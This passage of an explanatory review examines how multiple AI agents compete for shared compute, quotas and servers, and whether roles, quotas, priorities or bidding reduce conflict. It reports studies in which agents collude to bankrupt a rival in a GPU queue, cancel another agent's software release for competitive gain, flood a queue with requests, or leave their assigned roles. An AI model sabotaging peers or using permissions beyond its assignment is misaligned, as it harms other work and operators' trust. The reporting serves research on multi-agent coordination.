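- In the self-first condition, the agent's main goal was the quality of its own work, and its secondary goal was to avoid throttling.
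- In the system-first condition, avoiding throttling came first and quality second.
- In the condition with no stated priority, the prompt asked for high quality while also avoiding throttling.

The agents overshot the server's capacity under all three prompts. The system-first prompt and the prompt with no stated priority led to less waste than the self-first prompt, but neither stopped the throttling. The agents received a report on the allocations and the size of the cut after every round, but some consistently refused to lower their requests and relied on the others to do it. The researchers concluded that prompts alone may not be enough and that such systems may need stronger coordination or hard limits.

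The experiment shows that different roles are not enough to prevent contention. It can't show how much they help, because Huang and colleagues had no comparison group of agents without roles. The five agents also had similar needs, because they all had the same permitted range and benefited from more compute. In a real service, making a video may take far more compute than writing a paragraph, and the agent writing the paragraph might have no use for 8 units.

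In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), by contrast, four agents all had the same role. Each managed the supply of an electricity user with a surplus by day and a shortage at night, and together they took too much from a shared reserve that they could have sustained. Agents overused the shared supply both here and in the five services, but comparing the two cases doesn't show the effect of roles, because the resource, the rules and the number of agents also differed.

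Operators' instructions about how to decide can greatly affect how often agents overload a shared resource. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), three agents each chose whether to use a resource with room for one. They overloaded it in 25% of rounds when all three were told to be risk-averse, and in 89% when all three were optimists. Agents choosing by coin flip would have overloaded it in 50%. These were personalities rather than jobs, and an operator could give either one to a coding agent or a support agent.

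The same study suggests that agents which can't communicate might do better to decide at random whether to use the resource, each with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. With one place and three agents, that probability is ⅓ and overload occurs in about 26% of rounds. However, in another 30% of rounds, no agent uses the resource.

### Quotas and separate pools

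A quota of 4 units per agent would have ended the throttling among the five services under every prompt, because together they could have used at most 20 units. Like the cap on the analytics agent's tokens, the quota would have worked regardless of what the agents were producing.

Fixed quotas waste capacity when needs are uneven. Suppose the company splits its 100 units of model quota equally between the coding agent and the support agent. In a minute when the coding agent needs 80 units and the support agent needs 10, the coding agent stops at 50, 30 units short, while the support agent leaves 40 unused. A shared quota would have covered both, since together they need only 90.

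This problem is severe for memory, which coding agents use in short bursts. The most extreme peak that Zheng and colleagues recorded was 15.4 times the agent's average and lasted only a second or two. If the operator sets the memory limit at that peak, more than 90% of the memory sits idle. If the operator sets it at the average, the operating system kills the agent during a burst, and the agent loses everything it has worked out so far. A machine with 128 GB of memory has room for only 32 to 64 such agents if the operator reserves the peak for each, and they would use less than 36% of its processor capacity.

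Better forecasts help, but they don't prevent every rejected request. The scheduler in *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* planned its agents' requests in advance, but some were still rejected because the agents used different numbers of tokens than planned. The simulator followed the same rules as the planner, so it was easier to plan for than a real provider's limits would be.

Operators can also control when requests go out. HiveMind, a scheduler that Agyemang and colleagues built after three of their 11 coding agents failed, sits between the agents and the provider. It caps simultaneous requests and gives each agent a token budget. It issues a warning when an agent has used 85% of its budget, then stops the agent and saves its state at 100%. In tests against a simulated provider that allowed 50 requests a minute, five agents finished without a scheduler, but groups of 10, 20 and 50 failed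 completely. With HiveMind, the failure rates for those three groups were 10%, 10% and 0%. The scheduler used no information about what the agents were producing.

A cap on simultaneous requests did little by itself. In a simulation of the original incident, nine of the 11 agents still failed with the cap, compared with eight without any coordination. Automatic retries mattered most. HiveMind holds a rejected request and resends it, waiting a little longer after each failed attempt, so the agent gets only a slow reply. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they could not recover from, so agents that retry sensibly on their own would probably fail less often. Runs took longer with the scheduler because the requests had to fit within the provider's limit.

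Separate pools give each agent or group of agents resources that no other agent can use. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* recommends running agents that serve customers on different infrastructure from agents that work in the background, so that a surge of background work, such as reports, can't slow down replies to customers. Separate pools can also waste capacity, since the customer pool may be nearly idle at night while reports queue in the background pool.

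A pool also protects only the resource it divides. All of a customer's agents on Amazon's model service share the same account-wide capacity, so even agents with their own servers may all have to wait for the model. AWS therefore advises customers to track each agent's token use as well, and to buy reserved model capacity for agents that must respond quickly.

Roles can be used to decide how large each share should be. Choi and colleagues ran document, search and coding agents together on six cores. They compared giving each kind of agent two cores with giving the document agents three, the coding agents two and the search agents one. In the second setup, the document agents were also limited to running as many tools at once as they had cores. Together, these changes reduced the average response time by 32%. Document agents became 5.4 times faster, while search agents took 28% longer. With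 12 cores divided in the same proportions, the average fell by 23%.

This is some of the best evidence that specialization can help with compute, but the benefit came from measuring what each job needed and then enforcing a division. The improvement also combines two changes, the new shares and the limit on tools. When the researchers tried the limit separately on the coding agents, it made them 2.8 times slower on average, because tools that could have run at the same time had to wait in line.

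### Priorities and who gets shut out

Priorities determine which agent waits when there isn't enough for everyone. Unlike fixed quotas, they let low-priority agents use spare capacity in quiet periods. Zheng and colleagues tested memory priorities by replaying recordings of three coding agents, one high-priority and two low-priority. The agents needed about 1,233 MB at their peaks but had only 1,100 MB. Without priorities, the operating system killed one of the low-priority agents. When the researchers slowed the low-priority agents instead, all three finished, and the high-priority agent took only 2.8% longer. The test covered a single combination of recordings, so the size of the benefit may differ elsewhere.

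If high-priority work keeps arriving, low-priority work may never run. HiveMind also puts the smallest task first among those of equal priority, so a steady supply of small tasks can delay a large one indefinitely. An agent or department that can label its own work urgent has a good reason to do so.

A poor priority rule can even give agents a way to attack each other, as a second experiment by Huang and colleagues shows. Agents A, B and C had identical jobs, each needing one graphics processor (GPU) for six hours and later for another four. GPU time cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the lower rate, and received $500 for completing it. The second stage would have cost $600 at the higher rate, so an agent could finish only by running both stages in the first 20 hours. The three jobs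 needed 30 hours in total, so at least one agent could not finish.

Agents queued in the order A, B, C, and went to the back after finishing a stage. An agent that had just finished could move one of the others to the front. In four of six trials, A did this after its first stage, each time moving C ahead of B, who was next in line. In some logs A wrote that it wanted C as an ally. In others it expected the same profit either way and promoted C to upset the order, writing, "This introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me."

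When the move was free, A and C tended to keep promoting each other. A ran its first stage, then C ran its first, and then they ran their second stages in the same order. That used 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 hours, which was all of the cheap time. B still had $180, but its first stage now cost $900. In one log, C had worked this out beforehand and listed B's bankruptcy among the advantages of returning A's favour.

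The outcome was unfair to B, but the rule let two agents finish. If nobody had used it, none could have finished, because the three first stages would have taken 18 hours and no second stage would have fitted into the remaining two hours. The company could get the same two finished jobs by letting each agent complete both stages before the next one starts. One agent would still miss out, but the queue order would decide which one, and its competitors could not push it back.

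Huang and colleagues also tried charging $80 for each use of the power. A typically completed both stages, C completed only the first, and the alliance ended. The researchers counted fewer cases of monopolization, which they defined as some agents using up all the cheap time while another could not finish. But this sequence leaves four cheap hours and B needs six, so B was no better off than before, and only one job was finished instead of two.

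### Bidding for a share

An operator who doesn't know which agent needs a resource most can ask the agents to bid for it. Under proportional bidding, an agent whose bid is 30% of the total gets 30% of the resource and pays what it bid. The whole resource is always in use, unlike under the squared throttling of the five services. Payment is necessary to discourage agents from asking for more than they need. If the server had divided its 20 units in proportion to requests without charging, every agent could have asked for 8 and received 4, including an agent that needed only 2.

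Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested this rule on agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. In their two-agent example, each agent values the whole resource at 2. An agent that bids x while the other bids y therefore gains

2x / (x + y) − x.

If both agents bid 0.5, each receives half the resource, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. Neither can do better by changing only its own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If both bid 0.1, each still receives half but keeps 0.9. These lower bids are unstable because an agent that raised its bid to about 0.35 while the other stayed at 0.1 would keep about 1.2.

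When the prompt told agents to maximise their gain in the current round only, they settled at the equilibrium. Such selfish bidding can give the resource to agents who value it less, but Yao and colleagues cite a proof that it still achieves at least three quarters of the greatest possible total value.

In another condition, the agents played ten rounds, and the prompt explained that everyone would gain if they all lowered their bids together. Two agents did this and came close to the best joint outcome. In one run, one agent cut its bid to 0.1 while the other cut its bid to 0.2. The first agent received a smaller share than before but kept 0.57 instead of 0.50, and it decided to hold its bid and wait for the other to follow.

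The prompt recommended low bids and told the agents to match an opponent that bid low and punish one that exploited them, so calling their cooperation spontaneous would be a stretch. When agents in the study's other game, a contest over how much to produce, were told only to maximise their total gain over several rounds, they changed their behaviour slowly, and their final behaviour depended on their first moves.

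Whether lower bids help the operator depends on who receives the money. Two equal agents each get half of the resource whether they both bid 0.5 or both bid 0.1, so bidding lower reduces their payments without improving how the compute is used. If the operator hands out the bidding credits, it gains nothing from these savings. It may lose, because agents that agree to bid low no longer reveal which of them needs the resource more.

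Cooperation also depended on what the agents could see. Larger groups learned to cooperate when each agent could see every other agent's bid. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not approach the best joint outcome, even though an agent needs only the total to work out its own gain.

Different roles could make such cooperation harder. In the production game, agents kept acting alike when the product was worth roughly the same to each of them, but switched abruptly to selfish play when its value to them differed widely. A coding agent facing a deadline and an analytics agent compiling a monthly report may well value the next thousand tokens very differently.

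## Specialists compared with identical agents

A company that doesn't specialize its agents will usually run several copies of one agent instead. The second premise, that agents conflict less when their needs overlap less, compares specialists with these copies, so it matters how badly the copies would interfere with each other. Their needs overlap completely, like those of two plants of one species. Unlike plants, they have the added problem of tending to make the same decision at the same moment.

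### Why copies collide

Suppose the company replaces its support agent with three copies that share one list of unanswered messages. Because the copies have the same model, instructions and list, they all choose to answer the customer who has waited longest. That would be sensible for an agent working alone, but here one customer gets three replies while the next in line gets none.

Anthropic saw this happen in an early version of a test in which agents built a game together. Thirty agents running on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop".

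Chance can't explain this. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, work out the best that identical agents can do without communicating. If N agents each pick one of K options independently and with the same probabilities, the chance that they all pick different options is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K),

and they reach this limit by making every option equally likely. Thirty agents picking at random from a thousand branch names would therefore all differ about 64% of the time. Anthropic's agents could have made up any name, and most of them still made up the same one.

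Identical agents are less likely to avoid conflict when they have to choose repeatedly. Two identical agents that face eight tasks pick different ones with a probability of at most 7/8. To finish all eight in four steps, they must also pick different tasks when six, four and two remain. The probability that they differ at all four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs. The agents' similarity may not be the only cause of this flood of requests. If sending more requests improves an agent's chance of getting a job accepted, agents with different models or roles could have flooded the queue too, much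 as the five services all requested too much compute.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* includes a formula for what similarity does to demand. If N agents each request a resource with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is r, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

Average demand is Np whatever the correlation, so a company that looks only at averages won't notice the problem. For example, if ten agents each need the model in half of all minutes and the quota covers five requests a minute, average demand equals capacity. If the agents choose independently, about 4.4 requests a minute succeed on average. If they always choose alike, ten requests arrive in half of the minutes and none in the rest, and the average falls to 2.5.

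### An idle server

Better information can make identical agents collide more. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and let them choose between two simulated servers in every round. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two, so together they could finish all 16 jobs in two rounds.

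When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 first chose server A. The ten that A rejected switched to server B, which had been idle, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. Agents that couldn't see these counts finished sooner.

In the main experiments, A had failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. Ezaki and colleagues set up a final round with nine unfinished jobs and showed every agent a record of one request that had just succeeded at A. An agent that believes the record has a good reason to choose A. But if the other eight also choose A, its chance of success there is only 6/9, while it would be certain to succeed at B.

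This test was run on five models in October 2026. With four of them, all or nearly all valid requests went to A, which completed about six jobs while B stood idle. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but sent too many requests to the small one, and completed 4.9 jobs. The servers had capacity for eight jobs in total. Even nine agents that each independently chose A with 74% probability would have completed 7.4 on average.

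The researchers then added an unexplained number to each agent's prompt. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in another they all saw different ones. Both conditions used the same set of prompts overall and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. With GPT-6.1 Sol, groups completed 7.25 jobs when the numbers differed, 5.12 when they were the same, and 6.00 without any number. Agents chose A almost equally often in the two number conditions (158 and 160 times out of 216), but their choices were more spread out within each group when the numbers differed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved in the same way.

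The numbers made little or no difference to GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which kept choosing A. Haiku agents did spread out when they were told to use B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, and they then completed about 7.5 jobs. Telling Haiku how many agents were competing had no effect. Operators therefore can't assume that a small difference between agents will lead them to choose different resources unless the agents are also given a rule for using it.

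Crowding also does no harm when there is enough room or time. When only six jobs remained, or when agents had a second round to try again, the agents finished every job that could be finished, even though every Haiku agent chose A. Ecologists found the same condition for species with overlapping niches.

### The El Farol game

A standard example of this problem in economics is the El Farol bar in Santa Fe, which W. Brian Arthur described in 1994. The bar is pleasant unless too many people come, and everyone decides separately whether to go. If they all expect it to be quiet, they all go and it is crowded, so a forecast that everyone shares cannot come true. The bar can stand for any resource with limited capacity, such as a model quota or charging points.

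*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* put seven small language models in this position. With between 124 million and 410 million parameters, they are tiny by current standards, and were meant to resemble models that run inside cars or medical devices. The resource had room for C agents, with C ranging from 1 to 6. In each round, a model read a list of how many agents had tried to use the resource recently and predicted the next number. The experimenter's software turned the prediction into a probability, m, that demand would fit within capacity. The agent then tried to use the resource with probability

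pm + (1 − p)(1 − m),

where p is the agent's disposition. If m is 30%, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and tries 30% of the time, while an agent with p = 0 does the opposite and tries 70% of the time. Agents scored a point for using the resource when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise.

The study compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Learning (p changes with experience) | Groups of agents with similar p |
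|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | identical | no | no |
| 2 | identical | yes | no |
| 3 | diverse | no | no |
| 4 | diverse | yes | no |
| 5 | diverse | yes | yes |

When capacity (C) was below 4, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. From 4 upwards, levels 4 and 5 had the least, with overload close to zero when capacity was plentiful. The curves crossed where capacity was about half the number of agents (N), and groups of 11 and 15 agents had a similar crossover. The study concludes that diverse models increase overload when C/N is below about 0.5 and reduce it when C/N is above that. An operator can calculate this ratio before running the agents.

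The size of the groups explains this. At level 5, the seven agents usually sorted themselves into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. Three agents that move together overload a resource with room for two but fit into one with room for four. Grouping also limits overload when capacity is scarce, because it stops all seven agents from moving together. In the runs with 15 agents, grouping reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when C/N was 0.40 and increased it by 8.9 points when C/N was 0.67.

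The comparison with level 1 is less fair than the table suggests. The study labels that level "Identical LLMs", but its results were calculated from the random rule described earlier, a coin flip with probability C/N. That rule uses the capacity and the number of agents, neither of which the other agents knew. A well-chosen random rule therefore did best under scarcity, and there is no reason to think that seven real copies of one model would have done as well. Level 2, also calculated, is the closest to a population of identical agents that learn, and it had the most overload. Among agents that learn, diversity apparently helped even when the resource was scarce.

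At level 5, agents rarely overloaded the resource when it was abundant, partly because they left so much of it unused. On average, only three or four agents tried even when there was room for six. The matched coin, which is designed to fill every place, overloads the resource in roughly a third of rounds at nearly every capacity.

An agent can score well in this game without getting what it needs. When the resource had room for one agent, those that followed their forecasts scored in 84% of rounds at level 5, even though the resource was overloaded in 91.5%. They must have earned most of those points by staying away. A support agent that avoids the model whenever it is busy would score well while answering very few customers.

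*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* used larger models and told them both the capacity and the number of agents. With four agents and room for two, the resource was overloaded in 72.5% of rounds with large models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% with smaller ones. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin, it would have been overloaded in about 31%. The runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave to agents and in how much randomness the researchers added, so model size may not explain the whole gap. These models are now old, but the new models in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment also crowded onto one server, even though two of them could reason before answering.

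None of this tests specialization directly. All the agents in the El Farol experiments had the same job and needed the same thing. Using different models may make the agents' requests less alike, but neither study measured whether giving agents different roles changes what they request.

### The case for specialists

Specialization is easier to justify where agents physically obstruct each other or have to wait for the same tool. Around 2009, Giovanni Pini and colleagues simulated a swarm of robots that collected objects, carried them home, and got in each other's way in a narrow part of the route. Dividing the trip into two subtasks, with some robots working on each side and handing objects over, reduced the crowding and let the swarm collect more. The handover takes time, so the division is worthwhile only if crowding would have wasted more time.

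Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, turned this idea into a formula. They adapted Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a job gets when several processors share it. Divide a task into steps, let fᵢ be the share of the total time that step i takes, and let Bᵢ be the number of agents that can do step i at once. Adding the Nth agent speeds up that step by a factor of

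sᵢ = min(N, Bᵢ) / min(N − 1, Bᵢ),

and the whole task by

S = 1 / Σ (fᵢ / sᵢ).

They call S the task's parallelizability. When S is high, each agent can do the whole task alongside the others. When S is low, adding another generalist helps little, so the agents should do better by taking different steps.

Suppose a feature for the company's app takes 60 minutes to write and 40 minutes to test, and the company has one test server. Two coding agents can write at the same time, so s is 2 for writing, but only one can test at a time, so s is 1 for testing. The formula gives S = 1 / (0.6/2 + 0.4/1), or about 1.43. If one agent only writes and the other only tests, they finish a feature every 60 minutes, which is 1.67 times as fast as one agent alone. Specialists are therefore faster than generalists here, but a second test server would raise S to 2 and make generalists faster.

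The researchers tested the formula in a cooking game called Overcooked, in which two agents prepare soup in a small kitchen. The agents learned by trial and error and had no assigned roles. They were not language models. The researchers scored how differently the two behaved, from 0 if they did the same things in the same proportions to 1 if they had no actions in common. A higher score therefore means less overlap, the reverse of Schoener's index.

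Across 3,200 kitchens, agents specialized more when S was low, with a correlation of −0.49. The average specialization score was 0.77 in kitchens with one pot and 0.57 in those with two. A second experiment kept every kitchen the same size. The correlation there was −0.67, and in about 91% of test cases S alone correctly predicted whether a pair would specialize. Adding a second pot raised the average reward from 14.9 to 18.9, so it helped more than specializing around a single pot.

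A third experiment suggests that specialization is not always a sign of efficiency. The researchers enlarged the kitchens with empty space, some of it out of the agents' reach. This left the best strategy unchanged but made it harder to learn. Pairs making the three-onion soup earned less in larger kitchens, and they also specialized more when they could walk into the extra space. They probably settled for separate jobs because these were easier to learn.

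The formula also leaves out timing, treating the two coding agents as if they always reached the test server together. If the second agent starts 50 minutes after the first, the first tests from minute 60 to minute 100, the second tests from minute 110 to minute 150, and they never need the server at once. Together they finish two features every 100 minutes, which is faster than the specialists. They would fall into a staggered pattern even without a schedule, because the first clash would delay one of them. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes steps don't overlap and leaves out generalists that switch between jobs.

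Neither staggering nor specialization can add capacity. If writing took 40 minutes and testing took 60, the server would be busy all the time, and the company would get one feature an hour from either pair. Specialists would then do better only if they had some other advantage, such as not having to load new instructions and files each time they switch tasks.

Identical agents can also become specialists without being assigned roles if they can communicate. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a forum and a machine each, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Some built their own tools and began to focus on particular kinds of flaw. The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

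Much of that difference comes from where the agents looked. The independent agents were assigned to the core code, but about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. They found only 12 of the same flaws, so the company might want to use both methods. The experiment is encouraging about how well such agents search, but it shows little about conflict, since one agent missing a flaw doesn't interfere with another's work.

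### Timing, place, resource and job title

When every agent has the same job, the timing and order of their actions can strongly affect whether they get stuck. In a puzzle from computer science, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can pick up a second, and they wait forever in a deadlock. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five language models on this problem. When the philosophers all acted at the same time without talking, the share of runs that ended in deadlock ranged from 25% with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Philosophers that acted at random deadlocked in 13% of runs.

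Two additions to the prompt each eliminated Gemini's deadlocks in 20 runs. One told the philosophers to sometimes wait a turn or two before reaching for a fork. The other told those in even-numbered seats to take the right fork first and those in odd-numbered seats to take the left. Under the seat rule, the philosophers ate 0.73 meals per step between them, compared with 0.28 when they waited at random. Talking helped only if it went on long enough. With one round of messages before each move, 87% of runs still deadlocked, but with three rounds none did.

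Taking turns prevents two agents from reaching for the same thing at once, but an agent can still choose not to act on its turn. Turn-taking ended Gemini's deadlocks, while Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of runs because its philosophers kept choosing to wait.

Separating agents by place or by resource is more reliable because it doesn't depend on when they act. Two robots that stay on opposite sides of a narrow passage can't block it. An agent using server B takes no capacity from an agent using server A, though the two may still compete for a shared quota.

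Job titles alone do much less. Yuan and colleagues tested pairs of agents that had to collect eight items, such as coloured balls, within ten steps. An item counted only if exactly one agent reached for it. Some pairs had the titles "Leader" and "Follower", and some had instructions to work out whether the task required dividing the items and, if so, to take their own share. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

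| What the agents had | Pairs that collected everything |
|---|---|
| Titles, and instructions to take the most useful action | 40.7% |
| Instructions to divide the items, but no titles | 12.7% |
| Instructions to divide the items, and titles | 99.3% |
| Instructions to divide the items, and the names "A0" and "A1" | 99.3% |

"Leader" doesn't say which balls belong to the leader, so the title alone left both agents reaching for the same ones. An instruction to divide the balls failed too when nothing told the agents apart, since both then took the same half. Together the two worked almost every time, and a bare number did as well as a title. (With all randomness switched off, the titles had a small advantage, at 100% against 92.7%.)

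A role can help more than a number if it directs each agent to different resources, as "support agent" and "coding agent" do, but it doesn't separate three support agents from one another. The company could stop those three from answering the same customer by dividing each customer's number by three and using the remainder to choose the agent. The agents would still have the same role, model and instructions, except for one line specifying which customers each one handles.

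## Whether agents keep to their roles

Giving each of three support agents its own customers prevents duplicate replies only if the agents stick to their own customers. The argument's third premise is that they do. That depends partly on what the operator means by a role, which can be anything from a job title to a rule that the software enforces.

### Labels, capabilities and enforced limits

A role can be a label in the prompt, such as "You are a support agent", with or without a list of duties. It can be a capability, meaning tools, data or working methods that the operator gives to only one agent. Or it can be an enforced limit, where software outside the model blocks any action that doesn't belong to the role.

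Operators easily mistake giving an agent a tool for limiting it to that tool. If the support agent has a refund form but its login also opens the payments table, it can still skip the form and edit the table directly. A fixed order of work doesn't keep agents to their roles either. MetaGPT, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, makes them communicate in a set order, but *ATC* (2026) points out that an agent can still produce a message that breaks its role when its turn comes.

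Role labels may do very little by themselves. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) had GPT-4o-mini agents write programs that learn to make predictions from a dataset. Some agents had no label, and others were labelled "Data Scientist", "Researcher", "Data Analyst" or "Engineer". The table gives the range of F1 scores across these five conditions on four datasets. F1 measures how accurately a program sorts items into categories, and a perfect score is 100.

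| What the agent had | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label or no label | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| The same, plus an expert's procedure | 64.3–67.0 | 36.8–40.3 | 96.0–100 | 94.5–95.0 |
| The same, plus a tool that describes the data | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

The labels made almost no difference. The expert's procedure helped a great deal on three datasets, and it helped agents without a label about as much as those with one. The tool helped on one dataset and hurt on another, so a capability helps only if the agent lacks what it supplies. Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the smaller differences may be chance.

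This experiment measured how well each agent performed tasks alone, not whether agents came into conflict. Two agents with equal scores might still behave very differently when using a shared file. Still, the results give operators little reason to expect a professional title to change what an agent does.

### A packer with nothing to pack

Huang and colleagues tested whether agents in a simulated warehouse would keep to their roles when they could earn more points by leaving them. A picker moved items from the shelves to a holding area, and a packer shipped them from there. An agent earned 10 points for each operation it completed and lost 0.1 points for each second it was idle. The packer worked faster than the picker, so the packer often ran out of items.

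The agents couldn't talk to each other. Before each decision, they received the number of waiting items, both scores and each agent's last action. The software allowed either agent to do either job. The names "Picker" and "Packer" were the only part of the instructions that suggested each agent should keep to its own job.

The packer started picking in nine of ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of ten with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In four of the nine, it picked from the start. The score of one packer that waited fell to −18.8, the penalty for 188 seconds of idleness.

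Leaving the role may not have been a fault. The packer had nothing to do, and picking an item earned it 10 points and gave it something to pack for another 10. No rule forbade this, and many warehouse managers would welcome an idle packer's help.

Huang and colleagues define role instability as a change of role that makes the group perform worse. But they counted every run in which one agent did the other's job as unstable, and they did not report how many items the warehouse shipped. The experiment therefore shows that the packer left its role, but not that the group performed worse as a result.

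The packer's picking could have done harm, because only one agent could pick at a time. If the packer took the only picking place while the picker needed it, the picker had to wait, which is a blocking conflict over a resource. Suppose the picker needs 30 seconds per item and the packer, which is less practised at picking, needs 40. Each item the packer picks then delays the warehouse by 10 seconds, unless the picker would have left the place empty. With a second picking place, the packer could help without making the picker wait.

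Huang and colleagues suggest that the idling penalty caused the switch, but they ran no comparison without the penalty, and agents would still have earned points by picking. They also suggest that more capable models are more willing to leave a role when they benefit from doing so. Two models are too few to establish that, and both are now old.

### Three agents writing one report

Agents can also duplicate each other's work even after an operator has tried to divide it. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, an allocator agent divided a market report on a new coffee shop among three workers. Each agent sent one message, so the workers never saw each other's drafts. The user's request came in three versions, from one that named three separate sections to one that asked for a general overview and strategy.

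Workers duplicated more of each other's work in the nine runs where they saw the request than in the nine where only the allocator saw it. A likely reason is that a worker that can read the whole request tries to answer more than its own part.

Some of the worst duplication occurred when the user asked for an analysis of competitors and for pricing strategies based on it. Two workers would have been enough, but the allocator gave overlapping work to the third, which it could have left idle. In the three runs where the workers also saw the user's request, duplication scored 6, 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The request was also hard to divide because the worker writing about prices needed the competitor analysis but couldn't see the other worker's version.

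Huang and colleagues report that all 18 runs contained some duplication. This seems to conflict with their scoring guide, which describes scores of 1 to 3 as work with no overlap. GPT-5 assigned the scores, and each combination of request and condition had only three runs. The difference between the two conditions is more convincing than the claim that some duplication always occurs.

Two agents can duplicate work without conflicting over resources, for example by reading about the same cafés. But duplication uses tokens, so it can cause contention if the agents share a quota. It also doesn't prove that a worker disobeyed. If the allocator asks one worker to analyse competitors' prices and another to report on them, both can follow their instructions exactly and produce the same pages. This is more a failure of the fourth premise, about boundaries, than of the third.

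### How often agents leave their roles

Published rates of role-breaking range from very low to very high, largely because studies count different things. At the low end, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems into 14 kinds. Disobeying a role made up 1.5% of failures, compared with 15.7% for repeating steps and 11.8% for ignoring the requirements of the task.

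The 14 percentages add up to 100, so the 1.5% for disobeyed roles is a share of recorded failures, not of runs. If the average run contained three failures, up to 4.5% of runs would include a disobeyed role. Most of the runs used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found far higher rates by counting tasks in which any agent did part of another's job. This happened in 42.67% of tasks in ChatDev, another simulated software company, and in 25.33% of tasks in MetaGPT. In one case, a code reviewer told only to comment also wrote the corrected program. Cemri and colleagues studied the same two systems but looked for failures, so they may not have counted cases where a reviewer overstepped its role but helped.

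ChatDev tasks in which an agent did another agent's job took 86% longer and scored 21% lower for quality. Harder tasks might explain both, since they take longer and give agents more reasons to step in. Yang and colleagues found better evidence that overstepping does harm by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote, pushing it towards the pattern that its role instructions normally produce. The share of ChatDev tasks with overstepping fell to 7.75%, average quality rose from 0.76 to 0.84, and average time fell from 341 to 211 seconds. However, the adjustment may also have improved the work in other ways.

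These were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether they had overstepped. Larger models in the same study overstepped less often, which seems to contradict the warehouse result, but the two setups differed. The reviewer had clear instructions and gained nothing by ignoring them, while the packer had only a job title and gained points by leaving its post. A more capable model may be better both at following clear instructions and at finding ways to gain from unclear ones.

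An agent may also follow one part of its role and neglect another. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tested models against the behaviour of users rather than other agents. When Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as a tutor, its violation rate was 0.5% for the confidentiality rule and 58.6% for the academic integrity rule.

### When crossing the line pays

Kanchi's experiments address shared resources more directly, and they include current models. Two agents each prepared a software release by a deadline, using a shared pool of machines. Each knew which release was its own, but its permissions also let it cancel or restart the other's. Both agents had the same kind of job, so the experiments test whether agents keep to an assignment, not whether different roles help.

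In some runs, each agent's reward depended only on its own score. In others, it depended on the difference between the two scores:

R = 50 + (own score − other's score) / 2.

An agent that is losing can gain from sabotage even if its own release still fails. If it is going to score 0 and the other agent 100, its reward is 0. If it cancels the other agent's release, both score 0 and its reward rises to 50.

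Kanchi also varied whether the prompt listed actions against the other release as options, and whether it said what those actions would do. The tools and permissions stayed the same. The table shows how many of 52 runs included a crossing, an action that changed the other agent's release.

| Reward and prompt | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either reward, action not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
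| Own score, action listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score, action and effect listed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive, action listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive, action and effect listed | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The prompt's list of options therefore mattered a great deal. An operator might list every available action for convenience, without thinking of it as a change to the agents' roles. The zeros don't prove that leaving an action off the list is safe, though. In a small early version of a second experiment, GLM-5 crossed once in ten runs even though the prompt didn't list the action.

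In that second experiment, two agents handled security incidents and competed for one place in a queue. When the prompt listed the harmful action and its effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 crossed in nine of ten runs each. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had no crossings in 100 runs across both experiments. GPT-6 Astra had none either, but it returned no text on most calls, so its result is little evidence of restraint.

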